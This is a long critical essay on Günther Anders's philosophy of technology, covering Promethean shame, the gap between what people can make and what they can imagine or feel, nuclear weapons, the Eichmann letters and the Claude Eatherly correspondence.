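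The definition of shame fits this moment closely. A second ago the worker was a working part, and he still judges himself by that standard, so he can't accept that he is this clumsy leftover with an itch. He can't deny it either, because the hand he might blame belongs to the leftover as much as his wandering thoughts do. Anders compares him to a loyal party member who pleads guilty in the interest of the party and actually feels guilty. The worker looks at his hands, as T. may have done, and wants to sink into the ground.

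T. was supposed to be ashamed because he was born rather than made, but that hardly matters in the worker's case. The worker is ashamed because he has dropped out of something he belonged to, which makes him more like the child whom a stranger has singled out. This makes the example more believable, since many people know what it is like to hold everyone else up, but it also weakens the link to the perfection of products. A rower who falls out of time with his crew might feel the same shame without envying the boat.

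### Whether a thing can look at us

Jean-Paul Sartre gave the best-known modern account of shame in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). A jealous man is absorbed in peering through a keyhole when he hears footsteps in the corridor. He sees himself as the other person would, as a man at a keyhole, and is ashamed. Sartre and Anders agree that in shame people see something about themselves that they can neither choose nor disown. But for Sartre, shame depends on other people. A soldier on patrol may feel that a farmhouse on a hill is watching him, but only because someone could be standing at the window.

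Anders thinks people can feel ashamed before a thing. Before they learn any theory, he says, they take it for granted that whatever they can see can also see them. Nobody objects when a poet writes that the moon looks down kindly. He suggests trying to realise fully that your chair, your desk and even your mirror have never seen you, a thought so strange, he says, that it feels like air from another planet. He concludes that people feel seen by a superior thing because they feel ashamed before it, without first establishing that it can see them.

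The experiment works, at least a little. Anders also points out that Robinson Crusoe didn't run around naked on his island, but this helps his case less than he thinks. In Defoe's novel, Crusoe says he could not abide the thought of going naked, even though he was alone, but the reason he gives is that the sun blistered his skin. Also, if everything looks at us, then so do the chair and the moon, and Anders has to explain why only advanced machines embarrass us. He would say that they are superior, but then their superiority explains the embarrassment, and the idea that they look at us adds little.

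He also denies that a word for a feeling can be "merely" metaphorical. A patient who calls his pain dull has not borrowed the word from knives, since we understand both uses from a more basic sense of dullness. People find the right word for a state because they recognise themselves in it. This is a fair defence of the words people choose for themselves, but it is Anders, not the worker at the belt, who says that the worker is ashamed.

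There is a simpler answer in one of Anders's endnotes, where he remarks that the authority in shame is often oneself. The worker at the conveyor belt judges himself, in so far as he has adopted the machine's standard. Someone practising the piano alone with a metronome may likewise blush at a wrong note, although he knows the metronome can't hear it. On this view, a thing can make us ashamed without seeing us, provided that we have taken our standard from it, so Anders didn't need the idea that things watch us.

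### Pride, envy and hiding

When Anders read out his diary entries, one listener objected that we made the devices ourselves and ought to be proud of them. Anders asked who "we" are. Perhaps a small minority of inventors and experts could claim that pride, he said, but 99 per cent of people had no part in making the machines. Factory workers did, but their work is split into so many steps that nothing in the finished product bears their mark. Everyone else meets products as goods in a shop, and Anders describes a shopping street as a permanent exhibition of what one doesn't have. In the translation quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), the products are more often "proof of one's own insufficiency than evidence of one's power".

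This is a good answer to the listener, but it damages the theory. Anders had defined Promethean shame as shame before things *we* have made, and in the diary he accused people of giving their products an honour they owed to themselves. If 99 per cent of them made nothing, they owe themselves no honour, and the machines are impressive objects that belong to someone else. He could answer that people still know humans built the machines, but then they could be proud for the same reason, as millions were of the moon landing without having worked on it. The shopping street doesn't support the theory either, because what people lack there is money.

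Anders doesn't separately discuss the objection that the feeling is envy, and he sometimes invites it, as when he calls film stars our "envied" models. But his definition of shame lets him distinguish it from envy. An envious person looks at what someone else has and wants it, while an ashamed person wants to get out of sight. By this test, the patient who wished for "spare men" was envious, or just sad, and T. comes closer to shame because he hid his hands.

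Fear is harder to separate from shame. Anders says that the man in front of the computing machine is half frightened, and that anyone who has started on an assembly line knows the fear of not keeping up. A worker can feel fear before he misses a grip and shame afterward. But once he has missed it, he also has reason to fear for his job, which Anders never mentions.

Another listener said that he had never observed such a shame. Anders answers that people hide it. They become ashamed of being ashamed, and when this gets unbearable, they hide the shame instead of the flaw. He compares them to someone who wears a torn dress so confidently that nobody dares to see the tear. His other example is the bikini, which he attributes to Americans' shame at still seeming puritanical. This explains how shame could go unseen, but it gives no reason to believe that the shame exists. The essay's last sentence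 is worse, because Anders writes that anyone who denies this shame does so to avoid blushing at it.

The assembly line allows a better reply, because it shows when to look for the shame. If Anders is right, people should feel more shame when they fail at a machine's task than when they admire the machine, and they should feel it even if nobody else will find out. A psychologist could test both predictions on factory workers or people who use AI.

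### Whose standard the worker fails

Managers set the belt's speed, though Anders describes it as if it were a natural force. One can therefore object that a worker who falls behind has failed to meet his employer's standard, which reaches him through the machine. The workers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37 had also struggled to keep up with a belt, and the speed of the line was one of their main complaints. But they blamed the company and went on strike. Falling behind evidently doesn't have to lead to shame, and whether it does seems to depend partly on whom people hold responsible.

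The younger Anders might have agreed. In February 1936 he was trying to get from Paris to America and needed an invitation to show the consulate. He wrote to Max Horkheimer, who directed the exiled Institute for Social Research in New York, and offered him a "sociology of the immediate". In the letter, printed in *Gut, dass wir einmal die hot potatoes ausgraben* (2022), he explained that this would show feelings to be variants of social situations, beginning with the economic conditions that produce them. The essay on shame has little of this. Anders describes the worker and the belt in detail but mentions no foreman, wage or colleague waiting further down the line.

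Anders would have to reply that the worker feels ashamed before the machine no matter who set its speed, because he has made its standard his own. In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, he uses "technocracy" to mean that technology itself, rather than any group of technocrats, has become the subject of history, so that an employer is as much under its power as anyone else. The worker's example can't support a claim that large, but it does support the narrower point about shame. A man who learned his standards from his father can feel ashamed when he is alone, and a worker who took his standard from the firm can likewise feel ashamed at the conveyor belt. If so, the objection corrects Anders about where the shame comes from, but it doesn't show that the feeling is something other than shame.

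People may also feel this shame before other people. Skof (2011), in *Von der prometheischen Scham nach Günther Anders zur möglichen Emanzipation des Menschen*, suggests that people may be ashamed of not understanding technology well, and notes that anyone who doesn't keep up for a few years is soon considered outdated. He cites the German computer joke about the "dumbest assumable user". Someone who fears being that user is ashamed before people who know more, which is shame in Sartre's sense and doesn't require machines to be watching.

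### Anders's second thoughts

In his diary, Anders insisted that T. really was ashamed, but by the last part of the essay he is less sure. He grants there that the exhibition could make readers suspect that the shame is a metaphor. A visitor who only looks at machines, he says, compares himself with them "academically", and shame does not really break out in that situation. One could dismiss T.'s trouble as an emotional luxury. Anders had also introduced the idea cautiously, as a kind of shame that exists or is at least coming into being.

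His theory also doesn't require the shame to last. In one of the invented Molussian hymns, people long to fit into the machinery like rods among rods, so that they would no longer feel shame. A worker is ashamed only while something in him remains outside the machine, and he would stop being ashamed if he could become a machine part completely. Anders hoped for a different way out. In an endnote on the MacArthur story, he says that people can be ashamed that Promethean shame exists, and that this second shame may be the first corrective to it.

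By June 1979, when Anders wrote the preface to volume 2, shame was no longer at the centre of his thinking. He still lists assembly-line work among the experiences he starts from. But on rereading his essays, he finds that nearly all are variations on one theme, the mismatch between human faculties, and he doesn't mention shame. Political Theology aptly says that the shame "fades into" the gap. Anders changes the emphasis without taking back the earlier idea. However, he also writes in the preface that it is out of date to call human beings transformable, because they have already been transformed. If he meant this strictly, little would be left in people to be ashamed of.

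The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) asks whether we still feel Promethean shame or have become shameless. Anders's theory gives no easy way to tell, because people who no longer feel the shame would behave much like people who are hiding it.

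## Anders's case that making has outrun imagining and feeling

In the introduction to volume 1, Anders compares people who have fallen out of step with their products to bewildered dinosaurs loitering among their machines. He thinks the Promethean gap takes many forms and names four.

- **Making and imagining.** The usual example is the hydrogen bomb, whose effects we can't adequately picture.
- **Doing and feeling.** We can bomb hundreds of thousands of people to death, but we can't weep for them or regret what we did.
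- **Knowledge and conscience.** We can know about something terrible without it troubling us.
- **Device and body.** Machines demand things for which the human body was never built, as the air force instructor complained.

In each pair, one side is ahead and the other lags behind, with the body furthest behind. But the body is not a faculty in the way imagination is, and Anders leaves it out when he defines the gap again in the essay on the bomb. There the gap lies between a person's faculties, which now include thinking. In the introduction he had placed the gap mainly between people and their products, but in the essay he places it within each person.

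Anders treats the gap between device and body as the same thing as the gap between what people can do and what they can feel, and says it hardly matters which two levels one compares. But the difference matters for the remedy, because a slower machine would close the first gap and do nothing for someone who has already killed more people than he can mourn.

Anders says production may be changing too fast, and its impossible demands may be driving people into a collective illness. He does not conclude that people ought to hurry up, as the word "lag" might suggest. He wants philosophers to chart the limits of every human faculty, as Immanuel Kant did for reason in the eighteenth century. He thinks the usual philosophical accounts of human finitude are too vague because they start from death and ignore hunger, which is considered a less respectable subject in metaphysics.

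### "Smaller than ourselves"

In the essay on the bomb, Anders argues that a faculty stops working, or no longer registers any increase, once it reaches its limit. His example is the destruction of a large city, which people can plan and carry out. When they try to imagine it, they get only a blurred picture of smoke, blood and rubble, and they can feel or answer for far less than that. A person can fear his own death, but sharing the fear of ten dying people is already too much for him, and at the thought of the end of the world the soul "goes on strike". Anders calls people smaller than themselves because they can do more than they can imagine or feel.

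Anders says that thinking, like making, can expand as far as we like, while feeling seems almost rigid. This seems to conflict with his crediting Kant with showing that reason has limits. The two claims are consistent if Kant's limits concern the kinds of thing we can know, because those limits don't stop anyone from thinking of a bigger number. The hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Anyone can understand that comparison, but reading it doesn't make anyone's mental picture of the explosion a thousand times worse.

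In *Torturing Things*, Schraube includes perception and even language among the faculties that are narrow compared with our capacity to create new things. Anders considers the objection that the gap is nothing new, since everyone knows that abstract thought covers a wide field and perception a narrow one. He answers that destroying a city is not an act of abstraction, and that imagining its destruction, which is what we fail to do, is not an act of perception.

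He also grants that unequal faculties are not a defect in themselves. They serve different purposes, and equal capacity would probably be a biological disadvantage. The inequality becomes a problem when it grows so large that the faculties no longer deal with the same object, as with the bomber pilot who told an interviewer that he had spent his flight thinking about the $175 he still owed on a refrigerator.

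Older moral conflicts, between spirit and flesh or between duty and inclination, took place inside one person, who felt them as a struggle. Anders finds the new condition worse because people no longer feel that struggle. Their faculties have become too disconnected to collide. The same man could work in an extermination camp and be a good father to his family without feeling any conflict between the two.

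But Anders uses "we" in two senses when he says that we can make the bomb but can't imagine it. It takes tens of thousands of people to make a hydrogen bomb, whereas each person imagines and grieves separately. Anders is comparing the output of a huge organisation with the feelings of one person, much as he compared a single body with the whole stream of products. He partly sees the problem. Elsewhere in the essay he calls it absurd to claim that most of humanity wanted or planned the bomb, and warns that the phrase "suicide of humanity" gives an alibi to those who control the bomb.

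This objection doesn't defeat the argument and may strengthen it. Labour adds up in a way that imagination does not. Ten thousand people who each make a part can together produce a bomb, but their blurred pictures of a burning city don't combine into a sharp one in anyone's mind. This difference explains the gap better than any special weakness in human feeling, and it implies that the gap will widen as organisations grow.

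### Knowing a number without grasping it

Anders is interested in how people can underrate the bomb even when they understand its physics. Some of its dangers did come from ignorance. The designers of the Bikini bomb expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. Better physics corrected that mistake.

Anders distinguishes knowing (*Wissen*) from grasping (*Begreifen*). He writes that we undeniably know what a nuclear war would lead to, but we "only" know it, and such knowledge is much closer to ignorance than to understanding. Someone can give the correct death toll for Hiroshima and feel no more than if it were half as large. Anders even suspects that people call out "I know, I know!" so that they won't have to know any more and can go back to living as if they didn't know.

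In Anders's view, the president grasps the bomb no better than a miner does, so the power to end the world is always in the hands of incompetent people. He repeats this in *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), a Spanish edition of the theses he wrote for students in Berlin after a seminar in February 1959. There he attacks the philosopher Karl Jaspers for supposing that people at the top can imagine the danger better than everyone else.

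This goes too far, because knowing which policy would make nuclear deaths less probable is also a kind of competence. A general who has studied fallout maps is more likely to know this than a miner, even if he grasps the deaths no better.

According to the theses, looking harder doesn't help either, because the senses show only what is near, while the effects of what we do now reach across the planet and into later generations. Anders therefore calls perception a false witness and says that only imagination, however inadequate, could serve as an instrument of truth. He adds that people who want to escape reality now take refuge in what they can see around them instead of in fantasy.

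Anders summed up this position by calling us "inverted Utopians", a phrase Konrad Paul Liessmann (2011) quotes in English in *Reflexión después de Auschwitz e Hiroshima*. Unlike ordinary utopians, who can't make what they imagine, we can't imagine what we make. The German verbs for making and imagining, *herstellen* and *vorstellen*, differ only in the prefix. In an English text of 1957, excerpted in Aphelis' *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (2013), Anders writes that our ancestors took it as a truism that imagination goes beyond reality, whereas now it can't compete with what we do.

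H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) looks like a counterexample, since it describes aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities 31 years before anyone could build one. Anders could answer that Wells invented a weapon and described burning cities, but that neither he nor his readers took in the deaths. This is a fair answer, but it makes "imagine" mean something very demanding. In that sense the old utopians probably couldn't imagine their happy cities either, since nobody can take in the happiness of a hundred thousand people. The inversion then lies mostly in what people can make. They are no worse at imagining than their ancestors were, but they now do things on a scale that their ancestors only wrote about.

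### Events too large to notice

Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too weak to be noticed. Anders coined "supraliminal" for the opposite case, and he uses the word in two senses.

In volume 1 Anders calls some events "historically supraliminal", meaning too large to belong to history. At the small end of the scale, his afternoon nap of three years ago was part of the historical situation, but no historian will record it. If Atlantis really sank, its sinking ended the history of Atlantis and so was not a catastrophe within it. Anders thinks a nuclear war would end history in the same way. Its planners might have historical aims, but nobody would be left for whom those aims could be achieved. He thinks it would also destroy the past, since something that no one remembers is hard to tell apart from something that never happened. In the theses he says that the ancestors would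 die a second time.

Anders counts even nuclear tests as supraliminal. He argues that an experiment is supposed to stay inside a laboratory, but with these bombs the laboratory is as large as the globe. His example is Aikichi Kuboyama, a Japanese fisherman whose boat was about 130 kilometres from the 1954 Bikini explosion and who died later that year. Nobody, Anders says, would claim that Kuboyama died experimentally. The example shows that the tests were real events with victims, but not that they were too large for history, since historians have had no trouble writing about them.

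In his theses of 1959, Anders uses "supraliminal" in a psychological sense, for a stimulus too great to produce a reaction or set off any "braking mechanism". He argues that the greater the possible effect of an action, the less we can picture it, regret it or feel responsible for it, and the weaker the braking mechanism becomes. He concludes that it is incomparably easier to eliminate a hundred thousand people by pressing a button than to kill one person.

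The end of humanity is hard to imagine for a further reason, separate from the problem of large numbers. Anders says it is already hard to think of someone we love as no longer existing, even though the world in which we miss that person goes on. To imagine the end of humanity, we would have to imagine that world gone too. He concludes that this exceeds the natural power of imagination, though he wants people to attempt it anyway.

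### Apocalypse blindness

If all this is right, we would expect people to fear the bomb less than they have reason to, and Anders thinks they do. He says he looked for fear and found none, not even as much as a flu epidemic would cause. He mocks the phrase "age of anxiety", which was popular with writers at the time, because anxiety had become a product that turned up even in advertisements for sleeping pills. He proposes "the age of the inability to fear" instead.

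Anders's evidence is thin. He admits that scientists were alarmed and people had organised mass campaigns against nuclear weapons, but he discounts the campaigns because they don't prove that millions were anxiously expecting the end. He seems to be looking for panic, but someone can fear a war and still go to work, particularly if staying at home would not prevent it.

Besides the gap, Anders gives historical causes for apocalypse blindness, including the belief in progress. For generations people expected the world to keep getting better forever, so they couldn't conceive of a bad end. Those who have given up the belief still have the attitudes that came with it, which Anders counts as another gap, between thoughts and attitudes. He also blames the belief for the way people hide the fact that they will die, and cites American cemeteries advertised like holiday resorts.

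As a result, our view of the future is short, and we throw, as Anders puts it, further than we can see. Writing in 1956, he says that 1967 counts for us as the future but 2500 does not. We can't think of the people who will live then as our great-grandchildren, he says, even though our actions may decide whether they live at all.

He also blames powerlessness. He turns the German proverb "what I don't know doesn't bother me" into "what I can't do doesn't concern me", meaning that people who have no say in a matter soon stop taking it in. He writes that thousands of people under the Nazis probably knew about the killing installations, but it was clear from the start that they could do nothing about them, so they lived as though they did not know. He thinks we treat the bomb the same way.

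This is plausible, but it competes with the gap as much as it supports it. If people ignore the bomb because they have no say over it, they may be able to imagine the danger but not bother to. They would then probably see it better once they had some influence, whereas a fixed limit on imagination would leave ministers and generals as unable to see it as everyone else. Anders claims that they are, but he doesn't compare people who have a say with people who don't.

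### Divided work and *We, Sons of Eichmann*

Anders noticed that defendants in the trials for crimes against humanity were often hurt or indignant that the court held them personally responsible for people they had mistreated or murdered. He thinks it would be a mistake to regard them all simply as hardened monsters. Many of them felt no remorse because they had only taken part, and taking part was what they understood by being moral.

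Anders calls this way of acting "mediality". Someone who works in a large organisation does something between acting and being acted upon. The organisation sets the goal, and he contributes to it every day without needing to know what it is. If he doesn't know it, he has nothing to examine his conscience about, so he replaces conscience with conscientiousness and is satisfied when he has done the job well. Anders says this holds in Detroit, Wuppertal and Stalingrad alike, usually with no terrible result. The perpetrators in the camps behaved much as their jobs had taught them to. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* explains mediality as technologies and chains of command that come between people and their actions, and compares it with the "banality of evil" that Hannah Arendt described in 1963.

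Arendt was writing about Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps. *Nós, os filhos de Eichmann* (Garcia, 2024) recounts that he received this task after the Wannsee Conference of 1942 and later hid in Argentina as Ricardo Klement. Israeli agents captured him in 1960, and Israel tried and hanged him. In 1964 Anders published an open letter to one of his sons, Klaus, titled *Wir Eichmannsöhne*, "We, Sons of Eichmann". According to the publisher's summary of *We sons of Eichmann*, we are all children of Eichmann's world, in which people may function as wheels in a machine without resisting or even noticing, and anyone could become an Eichmann.

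Anders calls the industrial extermination of millions of people "monstrous". In a passage that Liessmann quotes, he says the people who organised it "undertook this work like any other". A railway official who arranged a transport handled timetables and wagons, while another official dealt with the property of the people on the train. Each could finish his task without seeing anyone die, and the work looked much like other office work.

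The letter connects this to the failure of feeling, since six million murders remain only a number to us. A larger crime therefore weakens inhibition in two ways. It needs more people, so each person sees less of it, and the total is too large for anyone to feel, even if they know it.

Anders's evidence for the second effect is poor because his example of the button changes both the method of killing and the number killed. Killing a hundred thousand people with a button may well be easier than killing one person by hand, but so would killing one person with a button. Testing whether the number matters would require keeping the method the same. In September 1941 German units shot more than 33,000 Jews at close range in two days at Babi Yar, a ravine outside Kyiv. The SS later turned to gas partly because such shootings were wearing down its men. This suggests that distance weakens inhibition,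 which fits what Anders says about divided labour, but it is little evidence about the effect of numbers. Psychologists have since studied numbers separately.

Eichmann himself is a poor example of a man whose work hid its effects from him. He had visited killing sites, and in 1957 he told Willem Sassen, a journalist and former SS man, that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed 10.3 million Jews. He wanted these deaths, so he did not need a long chain of command to overcome his inhibitions. Anders's account applies better to the clerks and railwaymen under him, many of whom probably had no strong wish to kill anyone.

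### Auschwitz and Hiroshima

Anders uses the gap to explain both the extermination camps and the atomic bomb, and one can object that the two are too different for a single explanation. The Nazis murdered Jews because they were Jews, and hunted them across Europe to leave none alive. The United States bombed Hiroshima to make an enemy state surrender, and stopped when it did. The killers' relation to their victims also differed. The gap was supposed to be about effects that we can't picture, but a guard at Auschwitz saw the people he was sending to the gas chamber and had no need to imagine them.

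In remarks published in 1979, which Liessmann quotes, Anders calls Auschwitz "morally incomparably more terrible" than Hiroshima because individuals took a direct part in the killing, with all their hatred, cruelty and ambition. But he calls Hiroshima "incomparably worse" in another respect, because a few airmen with no connection to their victims killed a vast number of people in a moment, and weapons of that kind could kill everyone. He writes that the camps were technically clumsy compared with what a rocket base can do, and belonged to the nineteenth century. In this comparison he even calls them "harmless", though he says he can hardly write the word.

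He thinks they still share a principle. Both treat killing as a technical job and turn people into parts of a machine or its raw material. Anders had written in volume 1 that the camp staff did not act but "worked". Pollman finds the link in technological development and the division of labour, and quotes Anders's warning that anyone who merely gapes at such crimes as freak events will never understand them. In its original context, however, the warning is about the defendants in the trials, not Hiroshima.

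Anders's answer works, but it narrows his claim. Because he grants that hatred and cruelty played a large part at Auschwitz, he can no longer use the gap to explain why the Nazis wanted to murder the Jews or why the guards were willing to do it. He can still argue that the crimes at Auschwitz and Hiroshima both needed thousands of helpers who did not have to hate anyone, and that dividing the work made such helpers easy to find. This matters because a state that wants to commit mass murder will always find some fanatics but may not find enough of them. The narrower claim does not explain the decisions made in Berlin and Washington, and for those a historian has to turn to ideology and war aims.

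### Not yet imagined, or impossible to imagine

Anders often moves from the claim that people have so far failed to grasp what they make to the claim that they can't, which doesn't follow. For example, he observes that people don't fear the bomb enough and writes that they are unable to. They may just not have learned how, as someone who has never learned to swim fails every time he tries.

The stronger statement is obviously true in one sense, since a person who spent one minute thinking about each of a hundred thousand dead would need more than two months without sleep. But the same was true of the victims of a medieval plague, so technology did not create this limit. The limit also explains little about how people behave, because a person can refuse to press a button without picturing every victim. Anders needs a more specific limit, one that keeps people from being frightened or sorry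 enough to hold back.

Anders's own account of the past makes such a limit doubtful, at least for fear. He says that Christians who expected the Last Judgement felt a fear greater than any we can feel about worldly dangers, and much closer to the fear we ought to feel now. If so, people are capable of fear on that scale, and it is their beliefs that have changed. He could reply that those Christians feared for their own souls, with sermons and paintings to help them, which is different from feeling the deaths of millions of strangers. That is a good reply, but if he makes it, grief may have a narrow limit that fear does not share, and he can no longer speak of one rigid capacity for feeling.

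Anders's remarks on the history of feeling likewise imply that feeling can change. He says that emotional life has passed for an unchanging part of human nature because it changes so slowly. A slow faculty will keep falling behind as long as production accelerates, but it could catch up if production slowed down or if people found a way to train it.

Anders admits he doesn't know whether feeling is rigid. If it is, he writes, the situation is hopeless. But he suspects people may believe it is rigid out of laziness, or because of a theory of feeling that nobody has tested, and he says only a real attempt can settle the question.

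## Whether imagination and feeling can be enlarged

In the essay on the bomb, Anders asks his readers to find out for themselves whether feeling can be stretched. He says they need to train their moral imagination, the capacity to picture the effects of their acts well enough to feel and judge them. He considers this training the decisive moral task of the age.

### Moral stretching exercises

Anders recommends "moral stretching exercises" but gives almost no instructions for them. He thinks words can describe only the moment before the exercise begins. At that moment a person chooses something he has never properly imagined, such as a burning city, and recites it to himself to rouse his unwilling imagination and lazy feeling. This is like a call of conscience, except that the person does the calling himself.

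He admits that this sounds religious, and he accepts a comparison with the mystics, who also used techniques to change themselves and reach something otherwise closed to them. But the mystics were trying to reach a region beyond the world, whereas the bomb is in the world because people built it.

The exercises also resemble human engineering, which is more awkward for him. He had attacked experimenters for pushing the body past its limits, and now he asks people to push their feelings past theirs. He concedes the likeness and replies that the attacker's weapons determine the defender's. Human engineering adapts people to their devices, while he wants people to catch up with the devices in order to pull them back. (The German verb *einholen* means both to catch up with someone and to haul in a rope.)

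This answers only part of Anders's own objection. He had also complained that people were ceasing to measure themselves by their own standards, and someone who enlarges his grief to match a hydrogen bomb seems to be measuring himself by the bomb. Anders could reply that such a person is measuring himself by the people the bomb would kill.

### Can people make new feelings?

In an appendix, Anders argues that people have always made new feelings, so his proposal is less strange than it sounds. He thinks every new religion brought a new way of feeling. He says nobody would know the particular feeling in Giorgione's paintings without having seen them.

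His most detailed example is a symphony by the nineteenth-century Austrian composer Anton Bruckner. The music is so broad that everyday life seems small beside it, and a listener who follows it takes on some of that breadth, sometimes so much that it is hard to bear. Since a human being wrote the symphony, Anders calls it a device people have made to extend the capacity of their own souls, and he says that in music people do catch up with their product.

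The example shows that a feeling can be very large, but not that it can be about a very large number of people. Anders also says the listener's soul stays enlarged only while he follows the music.

Another of Anders's examples fits the purpose better but is much less encouraging. He describes Nazi propaganda as the production of feelings on a colossal scale, which the party thought necessary to make people accept its terror more easily. If he is right, feelings can change quickly and in millions of people at once. But the Nazis had the radio, mass rallies and a police force, whereas Anders's readers have to change their feelings on their own.

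### The "Commandments in the Atomic Age"

In 1957 Anders turned the exercises into a daily routine. He begins his "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which Aphelis reproduces in full, by telling readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". He then tells them to "have the courage to be afraid", to produce as much fear as the danger deserves, and to widen their sense of time until future generations seem like neighbours. He sums up the task as "widen your moral fantasy", and says that people have to do this "violently".

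People can follow several of Anders's commandments without enlarging their feelings. One concerns what he calls the "competence-craze". The division of labour has taught people that every problem belongs to some specialist, so they assume the bomb is the business of politicians and soldiers. Because they aren't allowed to meddle with it, they conclude that they needn't be afraid of it either. They can reject this reasoning without imagining the deaths the bomb would cause.

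Another commandment adapts Kant, who asked people to act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that they could want everyone to follow. Anders asks them to own and use only *things* whose built-in maxims could become their own. He says that a high official in the atomic field who searched his conscience would probably find nothing very evil there, and should examine his instruments instead. This may be the most useful idea in the text, because the official can work out what a bomb is built to do even if he can't imagine the result.

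Anders also warns that abolishing the bombs would not end the danger, because people would still know how to make them. The exercises would therefore have to continue every day, forever. But a thought that someone repeats every morning tends to lose its force, like the movements of Anders's worker at the conveyor belt.

### The airman in the monastery

Anders gives two examples of people who tried to grasp what they had done, both American airmen. The first, unnamed, appears in the introduction to volume 1. During the war he had helped to devastate towns and whole countries without thinking much about it. Afterwards he tried to take in fully what he had done, but he couldn't, and fled to a monastery. A year later the newspapers quoted him as saying "I still don't get it", which Anders calls the classic testimony to a hopeless effort.

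Anders doesn't say which newspapers, and the man may not have existed. After the war a story circulated that one of the Hiroshima airmen had entered a monastery to seek forgiveness. Robert Jungk calls it a myth in his foreword to Eatherly and Anders's *Burning Conscience* (1961), and says the officer had become the director of a chocolate factory. Anders may have read some version of this story, but nothing shows that he did, and the airman he describes had bombed many places.

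### The letter to Claude Eatherly

The second airman, Claude Eatherly, certainly existed. On 6 August 1945 he flew the weather plane that reported clear conditions over Hiroshima. By the spring of 1959, when Anders read about him in an American magazine, Eatherly had twice attempted suicide, forged a cheque and held up cashiers without robbing them. He was a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas, when Anders wrote to him on 3 June.

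The doctors in Waco spoke of a guilt complex. Anders told Eatherly that his guilt was real but of a new kind. He called Eatherly "guiltlessly guilty" because Eatherly had been a screw in a machine whose effects he couldn't see. Anders read the petty crimes as acts of despair by a man whom everyone insisted on calling a hero. He thought Eatherly committed offences that society recognised because nobody would recognise his real guilt.

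Anders then explained why he found it consoling that Eatherly could not come to terms with Hiroshima. He wrote that nobody can repent 200,000 deaths, so the attempt is bound to fail. But in his view Eatherly had to experience that failure every day, because nothing else could take the place of repentance and keep people from doing such a thing again.

In 1956 Anders wrote that the situation is hopeless if feeling is rigid. By 1959 he had an argument that works even if it is, because it requires only that people try to imagine what their actions would do. Someone who tries to picture the deaths he would cause and can't will notice that he is about to do something he could never answer for, and that should make him stop.

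It isn't obvious that he would stop. Compact also finds in Anders a different reaction, in which people whose imagination fails retreat into cold calculation. Failing to imagine a decision's effects also doesn't show whether the decision is bad, which people have to learn by other means. A health minister can't picture the 100,000 children whom a vaccine will save, but that is no reason to cancel the vaccine. People can infer from the failure that the effects are very large, but not how large, since they can't imagine 1,000 deaths any more than 200,000.

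### Huie's challenge

The journalist William Bradford Huie attacked nearly everything that Anders believed about Eatherly in his 1964 book *The Hiroshima Pilot*. According to a review in Time's *Books*, Huie checked Air Force records and talked to Eatherly's friends and family. He found that Eatherly had never dropped a bomb in the war and had flown back to base without seeing the explosion. Eatherly's crewmates remembered him being annoyed that others got the glory. His wife said that he slept soundly, contrary to the legend that he woke up screaming from nightmares. Time adds that Eatherly embellished the story himself once the press had made him a martyr, and claimed to have taken part in the raid on Nagasaki. The Spectator (1964) concluded from the book that Eatherly had never, as far as anyone could reasonably tell, felt serious guilt about either attack.

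Commentary's *The Eatherly Case* criticises Anders for relying on unreliable magazine stories and on Eatherly's even less reliable letters, but finds that Huie's case "stands unproved" too. A third author, Ronnie Dugger, knew Eatherly and corrected some of what Huie had written. For example, the Air Force had dismissed Eatherly for cheating in an exam, but Dugger showed that he had cheated so bizarrely that someone was almost bound to notice. Dugger thought Eatherly's interest in world peace was a mixture of vanity and real concern. In *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (Suri, 2025), the international relations scholar Anne Harrington says that Eatherly lived with profound guilt and couldn't stand being called a hero.

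If Huie was right, Eatherly still fits the theory of the gap, as a man who helped to destroy a city and felt little about it, but Anders loses his only named example of someone who tried to close it. If Anders was right, the example is discouraging, because Eatherly lost his health and his marriage through trying to feel what he had done.

We can't tell from Eatherly's letters which of the two is right. In his first letter, Anders explained to Eatherly what his crimes meant and suggested wording for a message to the people of Hiroshima. When Eatherly later expressed similar thoughts, he may have been describing his own experience or agreeing with a friend who had taken him seriously. The friendship may still have done him good. According to Commentary, Anders intruded badly on Eatherly's life, but partly as a result, Eatherly had found a sort of mission and was getting along better.

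### Anders on violence

Anders ended his essay on the bomb by hoping that a few individuals would publicly swear never to help make, test or use it, and that others would follow. Thirty years later he had much less faith in example and argument. In *State of Emergency and Self-Defense* (Anders, 1986), an imaginary interview, he dismisses fasts, and flowers for the police, as "happenings" that frighten nobody. He claims a right of self-defence against those who threaten humanity with nuclear missiles and power stations. He says that neither kind words nor rational arguments will convince such people, and that those who prepare or accept the annihilation of millions "must disappear". He regrets this, and considers violence legitimate only as a way to reach a state without violence. *Gewalt* (Anders, 1987) includes an interview on the subject, with replies from prominent public figures.

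Anders doesn't mention the exercises in the invented interview, so he doesn't explicitly give them up, but he no longer seems to expect the people in charge to do them. The remedy always had this weakness, because it depends on volunteers, and the people who most need to imagine a weapon's effects may be the least likely to volunteer.

His defence of violence also conflicts with his theory. He compares the nuclear powers' leaders to Hitler, who wanted to kill millions of people and said so. But according to the theory of the gap, the leaders, like everyone else, cannot grasp what their weapons would do. That makes them dangerous, but more like Eatherly than Hitler.

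### What the experiments measured

Psychologists have studied how feeling and generosity respond to numbers of victims, mostly without reference to Anders. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued the same aid more when the camp had 11,000 people at risk than when it had 250,000. The researchers called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the way one more candle makes a visible difference in a dark room but almost none in a bright one.

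Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated two of the 1997 studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They got the original result in both attempts at one study, but the opposite in all three attempts at the other, where people preferred to save the 4,500 from the larger group. Numbing of this kind evidently depends a good deal on how researchers put the question. It is also a judgement about proportions, which someone can make without feeling anything for the refugees.

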